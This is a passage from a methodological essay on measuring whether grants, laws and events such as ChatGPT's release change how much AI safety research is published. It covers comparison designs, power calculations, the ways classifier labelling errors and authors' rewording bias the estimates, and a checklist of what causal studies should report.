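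A grant also brings prestige, and comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off can't separate its effect from that of the money. Santoleri and co-authors separated the two for European grants to small firms, because some firms received an official mark of quality but no funds. Firms that got money improved, while those that got only the mark didn't. Prestige may matter more to a young academic than to a small firm, though, and a first safety grant could change how colleagues see a researcher.

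### The price of a change of topic

A funder can also announce a topic in advance and see who applies. Kyle Myers's study of targeted NIH calls from 2002 to 2009 measured how far each scientist's earlier work was from what the call asked for, without sorting papers into categories. According to the American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, the measure was how much of the terminology in a call's research objectives appeared in the scientist's past abstracts.

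One simple way to compute such a similarity is to treat each text as a list of word counts and take the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 for texts that use words in the same proportions and 0 for texts with no words in common. Suppose a safety call uses "jailbreak" three times, "oversight" four times and "accuracy" never, or (3, 4, 0). A researcher's earlier abstracts have the counts (0, 3, 4), and the later ones (0, 4, 3):

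before: (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5 × 5) = 0.48

after: (3×0 + 4×4 + 0×3) / (5 × 5) = 0.64

The researcher has moved towards the call. A yes-or-no label might show nothing, because it could call both sets of abstracts safety or neither.

Scientists deciding whether to pursue a funding call consider both the money and how similar the call is to their own work, but similarity matters much more, according to the American Economic Association's summary of Myers's study. In the 2018 working version, Myers used the ratio of the two effects to estimate how much money it takes to change a scientist's direction. A move of one standard deviation, which he describes as a small difference, takes four times the funding, a rise from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year. If the same proportional rule held for larger moves, two standard deviations would take 16 times the funding. Few funders could afford that,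 so it would be cheaper to recruit people whose work is already close to safety, such as those who study robustness.

However, Myers (2020) reports in the abstract that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. In the working version, the costs and benefits of directed research were about equal, so the conclusion seems sensitive to the details of the analysis.

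Evidence from the US Air Force is less favourable to narrow calls. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, in which Howell summarises her research, describes two kinds of competition that the Air Force ran side by side after 2018. Some specified the technology in detail, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, while others let small firms propose whatever they thought the Air Force would need. Winning an open competition increased patenting, venture capital investment and adoption by the military, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect on any of these. Part of the difference came from who applied, since the open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of defence contracts. But open awards had larger effects even among firms that applied to both kinds. Academics may respond differently from firms, but a safety funder's detailed list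 of research questions may not produce more safety research than a broad invitation would.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with about £15 million, would suit the similarity measure because it published descriptions of the research it wants. An analyst could score every AI researcher's abstracts against those descriptions, find out who applied, and follow the scores for several years. Myers could compare many calls of different sizes, but a single programme gives little variation in funding, so the analyst could not easily tell whether researchers who didn't apply disliked the topic or the amount. The institute could solve this by offering different maximum grants for similar topics, ideally setting the maximums by lottery.

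Funders also tend to issue calls on topics that researchers are already moving towards. When they do, some of the apparent response would have happened anyway, and the estimated cost of redirecting research will be too low. Similar wording doesn't show whether a paper also advances capability, so the papers still need a separate capability label.

### Researchers before and after a funding shock

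If nobody kept the losing applications, a researcher can compare people who received new money with similar people who didn't, before and after it arrived. The change in the unfunded group serves as an estimate of how the funded group would have changed without the money. Suppose funded researchers go from 0.4 safety papers a year to 1.0, and the others from 0.3 to 0.6. The estimated effect is (1.0 − 0.4) − (0.6 − 0.3), or 0.3 papers a year, which is half the estimate from a before-and-after comparison of the funded group alone.

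In a field growing this fast, the estimated effect of funding can depend on whether change is measured in papers or in percentages. If funded researchers go from 1 safety paper a year to 3 and the others go from 0.5 to 1.5, comparing the increases gives an effect of one paper a year. But both groups tripled their output, so comparing growth rates gives no effect. The easiest solution is to choose a comparison group that wrote about as many safety papers as the funded group before the grant.

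Howell's summary for NBER describes a study of a shock in the other direction, cuts to federal research funding, that she carried out with four co-authors. They linked everyone employed on grants at 22 American universities to tax, patent and publication records. A cut reduced the number of papers, especially the more basic and more cited ones, and nearly halved a researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company, but it doubled the chance of being named as an inventor on a patent. This seems to be partly because private firms provided funding instead and wanted to own the results. Anyone who measured output only by patents would have concluded that the cuts helped. If a safety charity withdrew its funding and AI companies replaced it, paper counts could fall for the same reason while the research continued in private.

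Three programmes are candidates for such a comparison in AI safety:

| Programme | Date | Money | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants | July 2015 | About $7 million | The conference series start in 2019 and 2020 |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | First awards in autumn 2023 | $20 million planned, about $11 million in the first awards | ChatGPT appeared a few months before the programme opened |
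| UK Alignment Project | Opened in July 2025 | About £15 million at launch | Most of the papers haven't appeared yet |

The effect of the 2015 grants is the easiest to isolate, because few people were funding safety research then and ChatGPT would not be released for another seven years. ETO's public labels go back to 2010, so they cover five years before the grants. But ETO's rules use the year of publication as a cue, so it would be safer to have a language model relabel the papers of the funded and comparison groups with the dates removed.

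NSF ran the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grant program with Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. An analyst could match each winner with five researchers who received a different NSF grant for AI in the same year and whose earlier papers were similar to the winner's. Everyone in the comparison would then have NSF money, but only the winners would have to spend it on safety. The analyst should count capability papers too, since a safety grant may free a laboratory's other money for capability research.

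Because funders often pick people who already plan to do safety work, the analyst should also compare winners and non-winners in earlier years. If the winners' output of safety papers was already rising before the grant and the non-winners' output wasn't, the comparison fails. Parallel trends are reassuring but don't rule out new plans, because a researcher can decide to switch to safety and apply for a grant in the same month.

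### What acknowledgments can reveal

Researchers can use papers' acknowledgments, where authors usually thank their funders, to find out who was exposed to which funding. The AI Safety Research Tracker searched for links to safety organisations and funders, and found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. About 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a link to at least one safety organisation or funder.

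These numbers don't measure the funders' effect on research. Some of the 120 papers would have been written without Open Philanthropy's money, and some papers that its money made possible won't mention it, such as those by a student who entered the field on a fellowship and later got a university post. The search also covered only part of each paper, so it will have missed some acknowledgements of funding.

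A more awkward problem is that acknowledgments can't identify grantees who wrote no papers. If 30 of a funder's 50 grantees wrote two safety papers each and the other 20 wrote none, a search of acknowledgments would find only the 30 and give an average of two papers per grantee, when the true average is 1.2. The Tracker also searched only safety papers, so it can't show whether the same people published capability research with the money. Authors also have some reason to be generous with credit, because a longer list of papers may help them get a grant renewed. Azoulay and colleagues considered this possibility in their own data.

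It is therefore better to measure exposure from the funder's list of awards, which gives names, amounts and dates, and to look up everything the recipients published. The acknowledgments are still useful for finding other funders of the same work and for checking whether the comparison group was unfunded.

### How large a programme has to be

Suppose a funder makes 25 grants and each yields three safety papers a year that nobody would otherwise have written. That is 75 papers, or about 6 per cent of the 1,282 conference safety papers that Silva counted for 2025. The programme would be very successful, but its effect would be invisible in the total, which had grown by 702 papers in the previous year for whatever reasons.

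A study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. If a forecast of the yearly total without the programme has a standard error of 20 per cent, or 256 papers, the programme would have to add about 720 papers. That would take 240 grants if each produced three papers.

Following the groups themselves requires far fewer. If the change in a group's yearly output has a standard deviation of σ, the smallest effect that a study can reliably detect is

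2.8 × σ × √(1/funded groups + 1/comparison groups)

With 25 funded groups, 100 comparison groups and a σ of three papers, the smallest effect the design can reliably detect is 1.9 papers a year per group, so an increase of three papers a year would show up clearly.

If two of the three papers would have appeared anyway, the programme adds only one paper per group, which 25 grants are too few to detect. Detecting it would take about 88 grants and 350 comparison groups. The 2015 round also looks too small. Comparing its 37 winners with 37 near-losers could detect an effect only if it were at least about two extra papers per project each year, and the effect would have to be larger once the regression allows for distance from the funding cutoff. The average grant, about $190,000, is unlikely to have produced that many papers. Finding no effect in that round would therefore be only weak evidence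 that the grants had none, and several funders would probably have to pool their records to learn more.

### Laws, product releases and the problem of 2023

A law or a new product affects many researchers at once, so there may be no untouched group. An event study instead compares people who were more and less exposed, in each year before and after:

safety papers = researcher effect + year effect + βₖ × exposure + error

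Here k is the number of years since the event, and each year has its own β. If the event caused the change, the βs for the years before it should be close to zero, and the βs for the years after it should move away from zero. A single before-and-after average would not show that a rise had begun two years before the event.

Laws are easiest to study when different places adopt them at different times. Howell and four co-authors used such differences to study American state tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. The credits increased the number of angel investments by about 18 per cent but didn't noticeably create high-tech firms or jobs, partly because insiders and relatives of the founders, who would have invested anyway, counted as angels. A law that rewarded companies for safety research could similarly lead them to report more of it without doing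 more, so studies should measure an outcome that the law doesn't directly reward.

AI law offers fewer clean comparisons. The European Union's AI Act covers companies that sell AI in Europe wherever they do their research, so comparing European with American laboratories would miss much of its effect. A better measure of exposure would be the share of each company's sales made in Europe before the law, much as the study of carmakers gave each firm its own fuel price. It is also unclear when the law's effect would begin, because the European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, giving companies more than three years to prepare.

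OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its effects are hard to separate from nearly everything else that happened to safety research over the next two years. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024. In 2023, NSF made its first AI safety awards, the United States issued an executive order on AI, and Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute. A before-and-after comparison could easily find a jump at any of these dates without showing which event caused it. Arithmetic can still rule out some explanations. NSF's first round funded roughly a dozen projects, so each would have had to produce about 35 extra papers within a year to account for the whole increase.

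ChatGPT made the dangers of language models easier to take seriously, drew researchers towards language models, and led funders and governments to act, all of which could have raised the count. The first two effects would have raised safety output even without grants, and the third means that some of the funding resulted from ChatGPT. Under rules like Silva's, a reliability paper can also be labelled as safety because it studies language models.

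Adding a year effect removes only changes that affected all researchers equally. Suppose that, after ChatGPT, language model researchers went from an average of 0.2 safety papers a year to 0.8, and other AI researchers went from 0.2 to 0.3. If 80 per cent of a programme's grantees worked on language models, their average would have risen to 0.70 even without the grants. If only 30 per cent of the comparison group did, its average would have risen to 0.45. The estimated effect would be 0.25 papers a year even if the programme had no effect.

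Matching grantees with people who did similar work before November 2022 would remove this error. Topics chosen after that date can't be used for matching, because the grant may have influenced them. But matching can't rule out that, among language-model researchers, those most alarmed by ChatGPT were also the most likely to apply for safety money. To address that, the analyst needs to compare grantees with equally keen applicants who narrowly missed out, which requires the funder to keep and share its rankings.

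## How labelling errors distort an estimated effect

All these designs compare counts of labelled papers, and some of the labels will be wrong. If the error rates stay the same, they usually make a real effect look smaller, but if they change when the funding arrives, they can make an effect appear where there is none.

### Errors that stay the same

Suppose a funder doubles its spending and safety's true share of papers rises from 2 to 3 per cent. The classifier finds 80 per cent of safety papers and wrongly labels 0.5 per cent of the others, so the measured shares are

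before: 0.80 × 2% + 0.005 × 98% = 2.09%

after: 0.80 × 3% + 0.005 × 97% = 2.89%

If the labelling error rates stay constant, the measured change in the share is the true change multiplied by recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.795 here. A true rise of one percentage point is therefore measured as about 0.8 points. The errors also reduce the log change by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32, which lowers the estimated elasticity of the share from 0.58 to 0.47.

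Both fall by a fifth only by coincidence. The log change shrinks roughly in proportion to the classifier's precision, which is about 80 per cent here. With a false positive rate of 4 per cent, precision would be only about a third and the measured elasticity would be 0.19. A constant miss rate alone leaves the growth rate unchanged, so false positives matter more than misses when estimating an elasticity, provided that both error rates are constant.

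When labelling errors bias an estimate, a larger sample narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 job adverts as remote or not, then estimated the difference in pay. The model missed 55 per cent of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid better than the ones it found, so the estimated pay gap was nearly 40 per cent too small. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and none of the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true gap. The label in that study was the supposed cause, whereas a safety label is the outcome, but a larger sample has the same limitation in both cases.

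### Errors that move with the money

Now suppose that the research doesn't change at all. A field has 100,000 papers, of which 2,000 are about safety. Funding doubles, and the authors of 1 per cent of the other papers add a sentence about safety to their abstracts, which is enough for the classifier to label those papers as safety. The labelled count rises from 2,090 to about 3,065, or by 47 per cent:

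ln (3,065 / 2,090) / ln 2 ≈ 0.55

This is almost the elasticity that a true rise from 2 to 3 per cent would produce, and it is entirely false.

When the true share p stays the same, the change in the measured share is

p × change in recall + (1 − p) × change in false positive rate

When the true share of safety work, p, is 2 per cent, an extra point on the false positive rate changes the measured share 49 times as much as an extra point of recall. Small changes in how researchers outside safety describe their work can therefore move the measured share by more than a programme's real effect does.

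A comparison group removes this error only if its authors reword their papers as often as the funded authors do. According to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), the general condition for an unbiased estimate is that the labelling errors are unrelated to the explanatory variables, the true outcome and any hidden influence on both. Otherwise, the estimate can be biased in either direction (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). For example, unsuccessful applicants may also rewrite their abstracts in the hope of winning next time, which would raise the comparison group's count and hide part of a real effect.

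### Evidence that people relabel

The best measurement comes from company accounts. China's InnoCom programme cuts a firm's tax rate to 15 per cent if its research and development (R&D) spending exceeds a set fraction of its sales. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that many firms reported spending just enough to qualify. Chinese firms report R&D as one kind of administrative expense, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold. For large firms the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to report.

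Using a model of firms' choices, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounts for 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average. The share ranges from 4 per cent at the tenth percentile of firms to 42 per cent at the ninetieth, and firms with fewer good research opportunities relabel more. In their simulations, a bigger tax cut increases both real research and the relabelled fraction. The 24.2 per cent is a model estimate rather than a direct observation, because some of the drop in other expenses may reflect a real shift of resources towards research. A legal minimum for safety's share of computing power, such as the 25 per cent that AI Futures Project tentatively suggests, would create a threshold like the one these firms faced.

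Research grants show how sensitive a text-based category can be to wording. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses software to sort its awards into more than 300 spending categories based on their descriptions. In 2025 the NIH told staff to have language about diversity, equity and inclusion removed from many awards. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tracks projects in the minority health category. Among projects whose summaries didn't change, 99.4 per cent stayed in the category. Another 281 projects kept their funding, but their summaries stopped naming a racial or ethnic population, and only 15.7 per cent of them stayed in the category.

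Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped the name, and judged that 49 had also reframed an aim or another part of the study that concerned the population. The summaries don't show whether the research itself changed. This funder led researchers to remove words, whereas a safety programme would lead them to add words, but both change a count by changing the text.

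Climate researchers have faced pressure both to add and to drop the climate label. A Grist analysis in Government Executive's *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026) found that the number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, a drop of 83 per cent, though the article gives 77. The agency approved fewer climate grants, but the phrase "extreme weather" became more common, and researchers said they chose such substitutes deliberately. A government scientist said that a project on growing plants without soil had carried a climate label only to satisfy the previous administration.

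The evidence from nanotechnology is older, and weaker because it is one well-placed person's opinion. In *nano a gigantic label* (2003), Eric Drexler, who popularised the term "nanotechnology", complained that scientists were applying it to work they had done for decades, soon after Congress had set aside $2.4 billion for the field. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) suggests why applicants care about wording. At one foundation, an extra percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of winning a grant, after controlling for the topic and the applicant's record.

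Funding may also change what researchers study, not just the words they use. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won American energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. The winners' later publications moved closer to the grant's topic, especially under a programme designed to attract newcomers. But the paper measured this by similarity of text, which would also rise if winners borrowed the grant's vocabulary. Nobody appears to have measured relabelling in AI safety, so researchers can't assume that it is either negligible or as common as in Chinese tax returns.

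### Vocabulary, dates and dual-purpose papers

Researchers' vocabulary also changes without any incentive from the funder under study. According to *Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology*, fewer than 10 per cent of nanotechnology papers used a term beginning "nano-" in the early 1990s, compared with nearly 80 per cent by 2010. A search for that prefix would have shown about eightfold growth even if the number of papers had stayed the same. Language models have since added to the drift. Earlier work summarised in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) found that words these models overuse have become more common in journal abstracts since ChatGPT appeared. If a classifier treats one of those words as a sign of safety research, the number of papers it labels as safety research will rise fastest among authors who use language models most.

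A year effect removes drift in the classifier's accuracy only when the drift affects the funded and comparison groups equally. Suppose safety's true share of research rises from 10 to 15 per cent in both groups, so the grant has no effect. The funded group works mostly on language models, where terms change quickly, and the classifier's recall there falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Recall in the comparison group stays at 80 per cent. With a constant false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the measured share rises from 8.5 to 9.4 per cent in the funded group and from 8.5 to 12.4 per cent in the comparison group. The grant therefore appears to have reduced safety's share by 3 percentage points.

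A classifier that uses publication year as evidence can cause a similar error, because the date changes the labels of borderline papers only. If such papers make up 10 per cent of the funded group's output and 4 per cent of the comparison group's, and a rule stops rejecting them in 2016, the funded group appears to gain 6 percentage points on the comparison group that year. ETO doesn't list the dates its rules use. A 2016 cut-off would especially distort a study of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, because the first papers they funded would have appeared around then.

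Dual-purpose papers cause trouble when an analyst uses capability papers as the comparison, because the grant may change their number too. Suppose a group writes 100 safety and 200 capability papers a year, and a grant leads it to write 30 more on training from human feedback. The apparent effect depends on where those 30 go:

| Label for the 30 papers | Growth in safety papers | Growth in capability papers | Difference in log growth |
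|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 30% | 0% | +0.26 |
| Capability only | 0% | 15% | −0.14 |
| Both | 30% | 15% | +0.12 |

It is safer to compare funded people with unfunded people, and to estimate the effect on safety and capability papers separately.

### Remedies and what they cost

If papers are labelled from their methods sections, authors can't easily change the label just by rewording. Labelling a methods section with a language model costs about ten times as much as labelling an abstract if the section is ten times as long. Access is a larger problem, because only two of the sources for ETO's corpus supply full text. Dropping papers without full text could distort the comparison if funded authors post more preprints. Methods sections may also not show why a technique matters for safety, so the labels may miss more safety papers.

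An effect is worth estimating from both abstracts and full texts. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) did this in a study of how American economists reacted when lists of words that the government had flagged became public in 2025. Economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use the flagged words about gender, race or the environment, relative to economists at other American universities. For papers that used the words most densely, the full-text estimates were mostly imprecise but had the same sign as those from abstracts. About half of the decline came from papers whose main question concerned one of these topics, which suggests that more than the wording of abstracts changed.

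Removing the year, venue, authors, acknowledgments and grant numbers before labelling helps hide a paper's date and funder, and has almost no downside. The text can still reveal the date, since a paper that tests GPT-4, for example, can't have been written in 2019. Heavier editing also removes useful evidence. When Farahat deleted the sentences that mentioned pay from job adverts, 6 to 12 per cent of the adverts lost the evidence that the job was remote. Human readers need blinding too. In Farahat's data, the relationship between a reader's "remote" labels and pay was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary, though the difference could have been chance.

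An average error rate for the whole collection can't show whether errors change with funding, so people have to check labels in four separate audits, covering the funded and comparison groups before and after the grant. In the example where 1 per cent of other papers changed their wording, precision falls from 77 to 52 per cent, and the share of papers labelled as safety rises by almost one percentage point. Reading 200 labelled papers from each period would clearly show the fall in precision. It would also estimate the change in the share of correctly labelled papers at zero, plus or minus about 0.25 percentage points.

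Those readers can't rely on abstracts. The NIH software classified the edited summaries correctly, and reviewers who read only those summaries agreed that 63 of the 70 no longer belonged in the category, so checking the labels against the same text would have revealed no errors. Reading the methods of 800 papers at ten minutes each takes one person a little over three working weeks. A programme with 25 grants may have fewer than 200 labelled papers in the funded group, few enough for someone to read them all.

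Missed papers take far more work to find. Each audit of unlabelled papers means reading about 4,800 abstracts, so four would take about 16 working weeks. Farahat's solution is to concentrate the reading where misses are most likely. The audits are worth doing because Farahat's labels would have passed a check on precision alone, even though nearly all the bias came from missed papers.

**Calculating bounds.** An analyst who can't afford the audits can calculate how much relabelling would account for the whole measured effect. In the first example, the measured share rose by 0.8 percentage points, so it would be enough for about 0.8 per cent of the other papers to gain a safety label by rewording, or four papers a year for a group that publishes 500. If relabelled papers made up 24 per cent of the labelled papers after the grant, as in the Chinese accounts, removing them would lower the measured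 elasticity from 0.47 to 0.07.

*RAW* (2026), a study of language models' refusals that relies on another model's labels, calculates how much mislabelling would reverse the sign of each estimate. It then compares that threshold with how often a second model disagreed with the labels. This check takes little effort, but both models can make the same mistake on an abstract, so the error rate can be higher than their rate of disagreement.

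The estimate can be repeated under several definitions of safety research, though each extra definition requires another round of labelling and, ideally, another audit. If funding raises safety research under a narrow definition but not under one that includes reliability, papers have probably moved from reliability into safety. The reliability category should then shrink, much as other expenses did in the Chinese accounts. Reading the methods of papers near the border between the two categories can show whether researchers changed their topics or only their wording.

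The result of the economists' study depended on the definition. Rohner and colleagues found no comparable drop when they counted flagged words in any context. Their word list also matched 85 per cent of earlier papers on gender or race but only 25 per cent of those on the environment, so it would miss many changes in environmental research. The choice of language model can also change a result, so one of the repeats should use a different model. Analysts should name the main definition before seeing any estimates, or they may report whichever one gave the result they wanted.

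### What a causal study should report

1. **The text behind each label.** State whether the labeller saw the abstract, the methods or both, and list what you removed, such as dates and funders.
2. **The counts behind the estimate.** Give the number of labelled papers and the number of all papers for the funded and comparison groups, before and after the change.
3. **Four audits.** Give the precision and false omission rate in each group and period, how many papers people read, and whether they knew which group a paper came from.
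4. **The estimate with and without the correction for labelling errors.** Include the audit's uncertainty in the confidence interval.
5. **The break-even point.** State what percentage of other papers would have to gain a safety label by rewording to reduce the effect to zero.
6. **The neighbouring categories.** Show whether reliability, ethics or general machine learning shrank in the funded group as safety grew.
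7. **Results from abstracts and from methods sections,** using the same papers for both.
8. **Every definition and labelling model tried,** with the date on which you chose the main one.
9. **Capability papers as a separate outcome,** with dual-purpose papers shown on their own.
10. **The labels themselves.** Release the paper identifiers, prompts and audit decisions, so that others can apply a stricter definition and estimate the effect again.
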